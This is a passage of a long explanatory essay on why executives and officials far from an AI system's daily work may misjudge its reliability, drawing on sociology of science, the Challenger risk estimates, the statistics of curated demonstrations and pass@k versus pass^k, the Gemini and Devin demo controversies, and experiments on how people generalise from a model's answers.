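# How distance from the work distorts decision-makers' judgments of AI system reliability

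## What reliability means and why distance might distort judgments of it

People who decide whether an organisation should use an AI system often have less contact with it than the people who work with it. An executive, board member or government official may know the system from a demonstration, a page of test scores and a colleague's summary, while a clerk or engineer may know it from months of correcting its mistakes. The decision-makers might therefore think too well of the system. Decades ago, sociologists suggested similar things about physics and nuclear missiles, though some of them found the idea too simple.

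Suppose an airline is trying out an AI agent for customer service, which is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as the bookings database and the payment system. An executive watches the agent handle a cancellation, a seat change and a refund, and all three go well. An employee in the same building checks a hundred of the agent's cases every week against the airline's rules. In an ordinary week, the agent gets ten of them wrong, for example by refunding the wrong amount or changing a booking without an identity check. When the two meet, they disagree about whether the agent should take over the whole desk, and each can point to cases they saw themselves.

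The executive and the employee disagree partly because they are talking about different things. The executive has seen the agent's capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time, and one good refund is enough to show that the agent can process a refund. The employee is talking about reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system does a task under ordinary variation, and how bad its failures are. The executive has learned very little about reliability, because an agent that fails one request in ten will usually complete three in a row.

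In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tried to quantify reliability. They studied how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making certify dangerous machinery, and drew from that work four properties that an average success rate does not show: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

To measure consistency, they run the same task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and give the task a score of (2*p* − 1)². A task on which the agent always succeeds scores 1, and so does a task on which it always fails, because the employee can learn to send that sort of request to a human colleague. Success in four runs out of five gives 0.36, and the score falls to zero when half the runs succeed, since the next result is then impossible to predict. Researchers also distinguish pass@k, the chance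 that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. A decent pass@k is enough to produce the executive's impression, but an airline with thousands of customers a day needs a high pass^k.

Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. The alterations are mundane, such as a tool timing out, a database returning its fields in a new order, or a customer asking to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

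Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence helps people anticipate its failures. One part of it is calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent should be right in 80 percent of the cases it marks as 80 percent sure. But an agent that gave 90 percent confidence to every case and got 90 percent of them right would be perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still wouldn't help the employee find the cases it got wrong. So Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination. They pair each success with each failure and count how often the success had the higher confidence.

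Safety, in their narrow sense, depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm the breach does. The score is 1 minus the product of the two. They keep it out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a catastrophe on the hundredth would still have a high average.

They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. τ-bench simulates airline customer service much like that described above, and GAIA sets 165 tasks for a general assistant with a web browser and files. Each model attempted every task five times. Accuracy rose a great deal over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many still had trouble when someone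 reworded the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The newest models broke the fewest rules, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The size of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends on some debatable choices. Rabanser and colleagues weight consistency, robustness and predictability equally, use a single agent design for each benchmark, and include only 26 airline tasks, having dropped 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Even so, the result suggests that the executive's position could be a source of error, because headline success rates have improved much faster than the reliability that people use them to judge. How much this matters depends on the job, since the same agent can be a good assistant to a clerk who approves each refund but a bad replacement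 for that clerk.

### Three kinds of distance

The executive is a decision-maker, someone who approves, funds, regulates or oversees an AI system. The employee is a practitioner, someone whose job includes building the system, operating it or checking its work. "Practitioner" covers both the engineer who built the agent and the employee who checks its refunds, and those two may disagree.

"Distance from the work" can mean that the executive lacks any of three things the employee has.

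One is hands-on use. The executive has never typed a request into the agent, and so has never seen a small change of wording turn a success into a failure. Another is the expertise to spot errors in the task. If the agent applies the wrong fare rule and writes a courteous, fluent message about it, somebody who doesn't know the fare rules will see a satisfied customer. A third is access to unselected results. The team that ran the demonstration probably picked three requests that it expected to go well, and may have tried several more beforehand. Results chosen for showing, with the failed or weaker attempts left out, are curated output, and even someone with long hands-on experience and the expertise to spot errors can learn little from them.

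A person can have expertise, hands-on use or unselected results without having the other two. A board member who once ran the refunds desk has the expertise but hasn't used the agent or seen an unselected set of its results. A developer may run the agent all day without knowing the fare rules well enough to notice a bad refund. An outside auditor with a random sample of the agent's logs has unselected results but may lack the other two. The distinction matters mostly because each gap needs a different remedy. Giving the executive an account and an afternoon to try the agent provides hands-on use, but it doesn't teach the fare rules, and an afternoon's worth of cases is still a small sample.

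The employee is also distant from the agent's work in some respects. Suppose the hundred weekly cases reach the employee because customers complained about them or because the agent flagged them as doubtful. Ten errors in a hundred then overstates the agent's overall error rate, and the employee may come to think the agent is less reliable than it is. Alternatively, after months in which most cases are fine, the employee may start approving them with little scrutiny. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on its lack of warnings, without adequate checking. Psychologists call the two resulting mistakes overtrust (relying on a system when it is wrong) and undertrust (rejecting it when it is right). Predicting which of them distance should produce requires a theory, because the definition of distance doesn't settle it.

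### Enchantment and the certainty trough

The best-known theory comes from the sociology of science. Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has studied how physicists settle disputes, said in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that "distance lends enchantment" in science as in love.

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, use the term "core-set" for the scientists whose own experiments or theories bear directly on a scientific controversy, often no more than a dozen people. Members of the core-set constantly hear one another's objections and are slow to become completely certain about anything. The greatest certainty, at least in the short term, appears just outside the core-set, among scientists who work on something else. Collins and Evans offer two reasons. People outside the core-set learn about the dispute through journals, colleagues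 and the media, which have to condense and simplify it. They also use the knowledge to make decisions, and these are usually yes-or-no choices, such as whether a government should fund cold-fusion research. Small uncertainties don't help them choose, and remaining doubts become harder to keep up once the decision is made.

Both reasons apply fairly well to the airline. The executive gets a summary, which has to leave out some of the ten weekly errors or their circumstances. The board then has to approve or reject the whole agent.

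Collins and Evans, however, describe certainty about a conclusion, and that conclusion can be unfavourable. Most scientists outside the cold-fusion dispute became quite sure that cold fusion was not real. Similarly, one embarrassing news story might make a distant executive very sure that AI agents are useless. Distance could therefore make people's opinions firmer without making them more favourable, so a study showing that executives are confident would not show that they overrate the system. Collins and Evans also describe what can happen when outsiders see a science too early, before its core-set has settled down. The outsiders expect experts to agree, and stop trusting them after seeing them quarrel and change their minds. An executive who opens the raw error log for the first time might react in a similar way and come to trust the system too little.

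This evidence is suggestive. The claim rests on case studies of particular controversies, Collins and Evans acknowledge that their account is broad, and their diagrams of certainty narrowing over time illustrate an idea and are not based on measurements.

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) proposed that confidence in a technology does not rise or fall in a straight line with closeness to it. He thought it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to have the most confidence in it and the people ignorant of it to be afraid. His model compares the uncertainty of three groups. The closest are the producers of the knowledge, who made the measurements and know what they had to assume, and their uncertainty is fairly high. Next are the committed users, who belong to the programme or depend on it but did not produce the knowledge behind it.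 They are the least uncertain, and MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty the certainty trough. The furthest away are the alienated, who reject the institutions behind the technology or favour a rival one, and they are the most uncertain.

MacKenzie drew the pattern from nuclear missiles. MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), follows the American groups that developed inertial guidance, in which a missile calculates its position from its own gyroscopes and accelerometers. It also covers senior officials such as the defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger. Missile accuracy suits the argument especially well because no country has ever fired an intercontinental missile in war, so any accuracy figure is inferred from test flights and from models of how errors add up. The people who made those inferences knew how many assumptions went into them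 and were less sure of the figures than the people who relied on them. Advocates of the manned bomber were furthest from the work and had good reason to doubt a competing weapon. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, made the untested state of the missiles a campaign issue.

The trough usefully corrects the simpler account, but its horizontal axis combines distance with allegiance. Committed users are further from the work than producers, whereas the alienated differ from committed users mainly in allegiance. A bomber advocate, for example, may know a good deal about missiles. With AI, a vendor's sales director and a trade-union official who opposes the agent may be equally far from its daily work, yet MacKenzie would expect the director to have very little doubt about it and the official a great deal. A survey that averaged their answers could find that distance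 has no effect.

MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, describes another case that fits the trough. In the 1980s a research establishment of the British Ministry of Defence developed a microchip named VIPER, with a formal specification and what was meant to be a mathematical proof that the design met it. *New Scientist* called it "the mathematically perfect chip", and other papers described it in similar terms. A businessman put much of a small firm's capital into licensing the technology. By the end of 1990 sales had disappointed, computer scientists in Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, had sharply criticised the claim of proof, and the businessman was suing the Secretary of State for Defence. The firm failed before a court could hear the case. Journalists and a paying licensee had treated as settled a claim that specialists were still disputing. This is only one case, and it attracted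 a sociologist because it ended in a lawsuit, so it may not be typical.

### Can the producers be the overconfident ones?

Critics have challenged the near end of MacKenzie's curve, which implies that the people who build a model should readily admit its faults. *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) reports fieldwork by the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen among scientists who build general circulation models, the large computer simulations of the atmosphere on which climate projections depend. Climate Audit, a blog by critics of mainstream climate science, reprinted passages from the paper in *Truth Machines* (2006). In those passages, meteorologists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research who used the models or wanted to test them told Lahsen that the modellers had a "fortress mentality". Lahsen concluded that users more removed from the building of a model sometimes know of limitations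 that the modellers are unwilling, and perhaps unable, to face. The modellers were partly aware of this, and one group joked about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite whenever its data disagreed with the model.

*Credulous Modellers and Suspicious Experimentalists* (Sundberg, 2006) supports Lahsen's finding. Sundberg observed and interviewed meteorologists at Stockholm University, some of whom built simulations while others took measurements in the field. The modellers said that a single dataset a model cannot handle is enough to rule the model out, but in practice they ruled none out. When the simulation and the measurements disagreed, they tended to look for the fault in the measurements, or to say that the model's physics was sound and something peripheral, such as the coarseness of its grid, must be to blame.

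Sundberg and Lahsen explain this differently. Sundberg summarises Lahsen as arguing that modellers' careers depend on how well their models perform, which makes it hard for them to doubt the models. Sundberg puts more weight on daily practice, which shapes what each group counts as a good result. One modeller showed Sundberg a chart of a simulation and a set of observations, and said that a modeller would think the two curves agreed but a field researcher would not. If Sundberg is right, there may be no neutral fact about who is overconfident until somebody sets the standard for a good result. At the airline, for example, the engineer who built the agent may score a case as a success because the refund went through, while the employee scores it as a failure because nobody checked the customer's identity.

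Sundberg's study covers one department, with 19 recorded interviews, and Lahsen's evidence is also ethnographic, so neither can show how common the pattern is. But one clear counterexample weakens the rule that producers doubt more, and there appear to be at least two. Those Lahsen calls close users, who have the expertise and see the system's output but did not build it, may be best placed to see its faults. At the airline, the close user is the employee, and the engineer's opinion deserves more suspicion than MacKenzie's curve suggests.

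### The Shuttle estimates

Such disagreements are rarely recorded in numbers. A famous exception comes from the investigation of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix written for the presidential commission on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that management's figure would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

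These estimates could be checked against the record of earlier flights. NASA's range safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and counted 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that the technology of the day could reach 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets were unmanned, and that on a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

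The shuttles' eventual loss rate was closer to the engineers' estimates than to the managers'. The shuttles flew 135 missions before they retired in 2011, and two ended in the loss of the crew, about 1 in 68. The engineers' figures call for some caution because Feynman and the commission talked to them after the accident, when a pessimistic number was easier to give. Even so, the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was far too low, since two losses in 135 flights would be practically impossible at that rate.

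The estimates so far suggest that distance makes a system look more reliable, since the people who ran the agency put the risk of failure a thousand times lower than the people who handled the hardware did. The estimates for the main engines alone fit that pattern less well. Management again claimed a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center, which oversaw the engines, estimated 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that made them, estimated 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. By Feynman's count, the engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. It would be fair to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that comes to 1 in 500 per engine per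 mission, before counting the faults that the engineers already knew about.

The manufacturer's engineers were as close to the engines as anyone could be, and they were some thirty times more optimistic than their counterparts at Marshall. Lahsen's modellers come to mind, and so does the fact that Rocketdyne was selling the engines. The consultant had expertise and no product to defend, and was the gloomiest of all, perhaps too gloomy. No shuttle was ever lost to a main engine, and at a failure rate of 2 in 100 a run of 135 missions without one would be about a 1 in 15 chance. (Engineers went on improving the engines after 1986, so this is a rough test.)

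Officials who had the data still misjudged the risk. They knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the radius. Because a ring in a laboratory test had held until someone cut it a full radius deep, they spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Erosion meant that something was happening that nobody understood, so surviving it on one flight did not guarantee surviving it on the next. The officials had treated a warning sign as evidence of safety. Feynman found a much healthier attitude among the people responsible for the shuttle's flight software, where a separate group tested each release as a hostile customer would and treated every late error as serious. This contrast within one agency suggests that how an organisation arranges its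 testing may matter as much as how close any individual is to the machine.

Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure and did not choose between them. Managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would suggest an almost incredible lack of communication with their engineers. Only the second explanation involves distance distorting judgment.

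### What each account predicts

Almost every story about executives and AI is ambiguous in the same way, so it helps to state what we would expect to see under each explanation.

If distance raises confidence, people who lack hands-on use, expertise or unselected results should on average overestimate the agent's success rate, and people who have those things should estimate it more accurately. Supplying what is missing should also bring the estimate down. An executive who reads fifty randomly chosen cases with the employee should lower their estimate. In MacKenzie's version, this holds for distant people who are committed to the project, but distant opponents will underestimate the success rate.

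Another possibility is that distance only adds error, in both directions. Distant decision-makers' estimates would then scatter widely around the true figure, leading some to refuse good systems and others to buy bad ones. Better information would narrow the scatter without shifting its centre. This pattern can be hard to distinguish from a real bias toward optimism. If an agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, there is far more room to guess too low than too high, so error alone will look like pessimism. If it succeeds 10 percent of the time, the same error will look like optimism. Organisations also deploy the systems that their decision-makers rate highly, so the deployments that later go wrong will mostly be ones that somebody overrated, even if just as many decision-makers underrated a system and turned it down. Failed deployments are therefore weaker evidence of a general bias than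 they seem.

The remaining explanation is incentives. Executives who have promised investors an AI strategy, vendors with a product to sell and employees who fear for their jobs all have reasons to state a figure that suits them, whatever they have seen. If incentives explain the distortion, people at the same distance should differ according to what they stand to gain, as the Rocketdyne and Marshall engineers may have done, and seeing the raw results should do little to change what people say in public. Their estimates should also be closer together in private, or when they are paid for accuracy, than in meetings. Distance and incentives can affect the same person at once, and in most organisations the people furthest from the work have also staked the most on its success. Experiments that vary one while holding the other fixed are therefore more useful here than further anecdotes.

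## What a demonstration can show about reliability

Access to unselected results is the easiest to study on paper of the three things a distant decision-maker may lack, because elementary probability shows how much a viewer loses without it. Many decision-makers first see an AI agent in a demonstration, either a recorded video or a session that the vendor runs for them. Unlike the vendor, the audience usually doesn't know how many attempts came before the one they see.

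### One good recording out of ten

Suppose a vendor offers the airline an agent that completes refunds correctly only 30 percent of the time. The vendor records ten attempts and shows the best one. The chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or just under 3 percent, so the vendor has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one clean recording. A competitor whose agent succeeds 90 percent of the time will almost certainly get one too, so both vendors will probably have a good video to show the airline.

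The executive can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a video should change their estimate of an agent's reliability. The rule multiplies the prior odds between two possibilities by how much more likely the new evidence is under one than under the other. If the executive starts with even odds between an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and one that succeeds 30 percent of the time, and the agent then handles a refund on its only attempt, that success is three times as likely to come from the better agent (0.9 against 0.3). The odds become 3 to 1, so the executive should be 75 percent sure of having the better agent. If the video is instead the best of ten recordings, the better agent is almost certain to have succeeded at least once, but the worse agent also has a 97 percent chance of doing so. The executive should then be only about 51 percent sure.

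The first few retries remove most of a video's value as evidence. A video that the vendor picked from two attempts justifies 66 percent confidence that the system is reliable, from three attempts 60 percent, and from five 55 percent. An executive who thinks it equally likely that the vendor made one attempt or ten should also be about 60 percent confident. Extra videos add little if each is the best of ten attempts, since five of them justify only 54 percent confidence. Five successes in a row with nothing left out would justify more than 99 percent.

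So a lack of unselected results can produce overconfidence on its own. An executive who mistakes the best of ten for an ordinary attempt will be 75 percent sure when the evidence supports 51 percent, even with no stake in the project. But if the agent really is the good one, an executive who discounts the video correctly will stay at 51 percent and think too little of it. Curated output therefore hurts vendors with good products too, and they could fix the problem by giving one number. "Nine of our ten attempts worked" favours the 90 percent agent by about 2,800 to 1, and "three of our ten worked" favours the 30 percent agent by about 30,000 to 1. (Real agents could have any success rate, not just these two, but the count of attempts matters just as much then.)

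### How much a clean live trial rules out

An executive who distrusts videos can ask to see the agent work live, without retries. Suppose it handles five refunds in the meeting and gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is *f*, the probability of five clean runs is (1 − *f*)⁵. Statisticians commonly set an upper limit on *f* at the rate that would give such a clean record a 5 percent chance of happening. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give this limit for *n* runs without a failure as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For five runs the limit is 45 percent, so the executive can rule out only failure rates above that at 95 percent confidence.

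A hundred runs without a failure lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 3 percent. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation above about thirty runs.) To support a claim of 99 percent reliability, the agent must succeed 299 times in a row, and for 99.9 percent it must succeed 2,995 times. Quality Magazine's guideline for medical devices is 299 defect-free samples where the risk to patients is high and 29 where it is low, which is enough to support a claim of 90 percent reliability. Carter and Woolson, writing about early trials of new treatments, warned researchers not to infer that a treatment is harmless because a handful of patients came to no harm.

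A small trial with no failures can still help weed out very unreliable systems. *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968), a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, dealt with spacecraft parts that work only once. Testing a part uses it up, so engineers could run very few tests. Benedict calculated that five tests without a failure justify only 5 percent confidence that a batch is at least 99 percent reliable and 41 percent confidence that it is at least 90 percent reliable, but 97 percent confidence that it is at least 50 percent reliable.

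Five refunds without an error likewise show almost conclusively that the airline's agent is 90 percent reliable rather than 30 percent. But they are much weaker evidence that it is 99 percent reliable rather than 90 percent. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of 99 percent at only 62 percent. An airline that handles a thousand refunds a day would get about ten wrong with a 99 percent agent and a hundred wrong with a 90 percent agent.

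A perfect record is also a strict requirement for buying an agent. An agent that succeeds exactly 99 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, and even a 99.9 percent agent would fail at least once in about one of every four such tests. A board that required a perfect record would therefore reject many agents that meet its own standard. It could get the same confidence from 473 runs with at most one failure, a test that the 99.9 percent agent would pass 92 percent of the time.

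All these figures assume that each run is an independent sample of the work the agent will get in actual use. The refunds an executive thinks up in a meeting are probably simple. A hundred successful simple refunds don't show how the agent would handle one with two passengers, a part-used voucher and a missed connection.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A video of the best of ten attempts in effect shows pass@10, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, made the measure well known. Codex solved 28.8 percent of a set of programming problems when it wrote one program for each, and 70.2 percent when it wrote a hundred for each and only one had to pass the tests.

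Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score of the best of *k* samples, as picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one attempt and 77.5 percent when the tests picked the best of a hundred. When the researchers instead picked the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5 percent. Most of the benefit of a hundred attempts therefore depended on having something that could recognise a right answer. A vendor choosing the best recording for a demonstration does this job, but nobody does it when an airline sends out refunds unchecked.

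Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the paper behind the airline benchmark described earlier, proposed pass^k for work such as customer service. To estimate either measure, a tester runs a task *n* times and counts the *c* successes. With C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*,

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

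and the tester averages each over all the tasks. If an agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten, any three of those runs include at least one success, so its pass@3 is 100 percent. Only 56 of the 120 possible sets of three consist entirely of successes, so its pass^3 is 47 percent.

An average success rate doesn't determine either number. For example, an erratic agent that has a 90 percent chance of success on every task has the same average as a patchy agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth.

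| Result | Erratic agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts at a task (pass@8) | almost 100% | 90% |
| Success in all eight attempts at a task (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| Five clean runs of the same random task | 59% | 90% |
| One clean run each of five different random tasks | 59% | 59% |

An executive who watches five different tasks once each cannot tell the patchy agent from the erratic one. Repeating the tasks would separate them, but if the vendor picks only one of the nine tasks that the patchy agent can do, that agent will succeed every time. Which agent the airline should prefer depends on whether its staff can recognise the tenth kind of request in advance. If they can, they can handle those requests themselves and leave the rest to the patchy agent. The erratic agent could fail on any request, so someone has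 to check everything it does.

The gap between the measured pass^k and the average success rate raised to the power *k* shows how unevenly an agent performs across tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that this unevenness can only push pass^k above that power. In Yao and colleagues' simulated shop, GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded about 61 percent of the time. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on about 2 percent of tasks. The measured figure was about 25 percent, so the model was dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, though they too are less consistent than their average scores suggest.

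Readers often don't have the numbers for this calculation. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only pass@1, the average success rate, and too often from a single run of each task. A single run per task has the same weakness as the last row of the table, no matter how many tasks there are.

### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which a person drew pictures, handled objects and did tricks on camera while a voice commented almost at once. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that Google later confirmed that its staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In the video, the model seems to work out what a rubber duck is made of after the person squeezes it, but someone had told it in a prompt that the duck squeaks. In another scene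 it seems to invent a geography game from a map, but the staff had written out the rules and given it examples of a right and a wrong answer.

Google had published most of this itself. On the day of the launch, Alexander Chen, one of its creative directors, set out the prompts behind several scenes in *How it's Made* (2023). In one scene, the model follows a ball hidden under one of three moving cups. Chen wrote that the model would not always get this right and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it, a failure that the video left out. The video opened with a caption about shortened sequences. *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* (Mon, 2024) notes that a further disclosure about reduced response times was in the description underneath, behind a "more" button.

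The Google vice president Sissie Hsiao defended the video at a conference held by Fortune (2023), calling it "completely real" because the prompts and the responses were real. That may well be true, but Google had shown an easier task than the one viewers thought they were watching. The Bayesian calculation covers a vendor who retries a task and hides the failures. An executive who used it to allow for ten hidden attempts would still have been estimating the system's reliability on the wrong task.

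In September 2024, after an inquiry by an American advertising watchdog, Google agreed to unlist the video so that it no longer came up in searches. The watchdog did not review the claims on their merits (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video*, 2024).

In May 2024 Google presented a prototype called Project Astra that answered questions about whatever a phone's camera was pointing at. 9to5Google (2024) described the demonstration as a single take in real time. A year later, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2025), announced in *Google I/O 2025* that live camera sharing was free to everyone with the Gemini app on an Android phone or an iPhone. Anyone who concluded from the 2023 scandal that such an assistant was far off was proved wrong within eighteen months. The release doesn't show how often the assistant is right, but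 it let users check for themselves.

### Devin and the twenty tasks

The start-up Cognition launched its programming agent Devin in March 2024. The launch page, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), presented videos of Devin fixing bugs, building a website and training a model. One video was about a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Wu wrote that the company had tried giving Devin real jobs there "and it could do those too!"

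A month later, the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs examined the Upwork video, and reports such as 80 Level's *First AI Software Engineer Creators Are Accused of Lying* brought its critique to a wider audience. The customer had asked for instructions on setting up some existing software, but Devin had written code instead. Some of the errors that Devin fixed on screen were in files that the customer's software didn't contain, so Devin had probably created those files itself. Only a patient programmer would notice this, and anyone else would see an agent fixing bugs and think it competent.

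Outsiders could try Devin properly once it went on general sale in December 2024. The research lab Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks over a month and published the full list in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded on 3 tasks and failed on 14, with 3 inconclusive. It spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service does not support. In another task, it produced a colour theme for a web page that looked fine, and an executive shown the page would have counted it as a success. When one of the team tried to modify the theme, they found that it did nothing and that the colours on screen were the defaults.

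Answer.AI's first two tasks both worked, and the team was excited. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a perfect record, but only 3 of the 20 tasks succeeded. In a random order, the chance of the first two both succeeding would be under 2 percent, so the team probably began with easier tasks, as people trying a new tool tend to. Later they couldn't find any pattern that predicted which tasks would work.

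Like the demonstration, the trial leaves a lot of statistical uncertainty, since three successes in 20 are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate from about 3 to 38 percent. Devin also had trouble with some of Answer.AI's in-house tools, which another company might not have asked it to use. However, an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI got a similar result in *Testing Devin* (2024), with one full success and one partial success in ten tasks.

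Wu had reported a similar figure below the videos on Cognition's launch page. Devin had resolved 13.86 percent of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. This was a big advance on the previous best of 1.96 percent, but Devin still failed about six times in seven. The close match with Answer.AI's 15 percent is partly luck, because the tasks were different and Cognition had changed Devin by the time outsiders tested it. Still, a buyer who relied on the benchmark result instead of the videos would have had a far better idea of what to expect.

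These results do not describe the agents on sale now. By late 2026 the best ones often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer. The trials are still useful because they compare what a demonstration suggested with what a count of all the attempts showed, and the same arithmetic applies to a stronger agent doing harder work.

### When one success is enough

A demonstration with one genuine success proves that a system has a capability, however many failures came before, which is why the Codex results were exciting in 2021. This proof matters to researchers looking for new capabilities and to regulators worried about dangerous ones, since someone who wants to misuse a system can also keep trying until it works.

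One success in many attempts may also be enough for ordinary work if the results are easy to check. Four months after the disappointing trial, the Liquid AI engineer had come to find Devin useful and published *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025). When unsure how to build a new feature, the engineer would start two or three copies of Devin on different approaches, compare the results and develop the best one. They compared this to giving each engineer three to five interns, with a limit of about five because a person still has to finish the work. Devin may have improved in the meantime, and the engineer had presumably learned which tasks to give it. But the engineer was also selecting among attempts, as Cognition had once done for its audience, except that the engineer saw the failures and knew what resources they had used.

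Suspicion of demonstrations can go too far as well. After the start-up Builder.ai collapsed in 2025, a rumour spread that its AI had been 700 engineers pretending to be a machine. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* rejects the rumour. The company had always said that people built its apps. It had also announced a code-generating product in late 2023 and released videos of it generating code the following April. The public, which had believed the company's marketing, came to believe the rumour without gaining any better access to the product.

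A live trial on tasks that the viewer chooses avoids most of these problems. The airline's executive could ask the employee to draw 59 past requests at random from the records, including the awkward ones, and have the agent handle each once while the employee checks the results against the rules. If all 59 were right, that would support a claim of 95 percent reliability for that mix of work. Running ten of them another seven times each would give a rough idea of whether the agent is erratic or patchy. The vendor shouldn't see the requests beforehand, because it could prepare the agent for them.

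## Experiments on how people form beliefs about an AI system's accuracy

The airline's executive could use probability theory to work out what to conclude from a demonstration, but people rarely do this. Experimenters have studied how people form their expectations of a system by showing them some of its answers, or a figure for its accuracy, and recording what they then expect of it. Most of the participants were lay people, typically students or online workers. Applying the results to executives and officials therefore means assuming that they form such beliefs in much the same way as everyone else.

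### From one answer to the next

An executive who has watched an agent handle a refund still has to guess how it would handle a seat change. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. It describes how strongly a person believes a model will answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

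To measure this function, they asked people on the survey site Prolific how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question, without naming the model, and let them revise the estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions. The researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, which ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

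For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn the pattern. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81 percent of the time. Its predictions suggest that a wrong answer has a 46 percent chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32 percent for a right answer. The effect also depends on the question's difficulty. If a model gets a basic question about colour right, people's opinion of its chemistry hardly changes, but a wrong answer tends to lower it.

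This is a sensible way to judge a person, since somebody who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one. Language models often don't follow this pattern. Llama-2, a model from Meta, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at simple arithmetic. It also kept track of the players in one puzzle about a soccer team but lost track of them in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second one right.

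A more capable system can therefore end up with a worse record. Suppose the airline is choosing between two agents that both handle refunds perfectly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also rebook a family across three connecting flights, but it cannot change a seat. An executive who sees the family rebooking will probably assume that the second agent can change seats too, and give it all three jobs. If the jobs are equally common, it will fail a third of its work. The first agent will fail none, because the executive trusts it only with refunds. Vafa and colleagues give a similar example with calculus. They also prove that whenever one model can do everything another can, and neither is perfect or useless, some way of choosing tasks gives the weaker model the better record. The proof does not show that such reversals are common.

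To find out whether it happens, they scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the results. If *b* is the person's belief that the model will be right, and *y* is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

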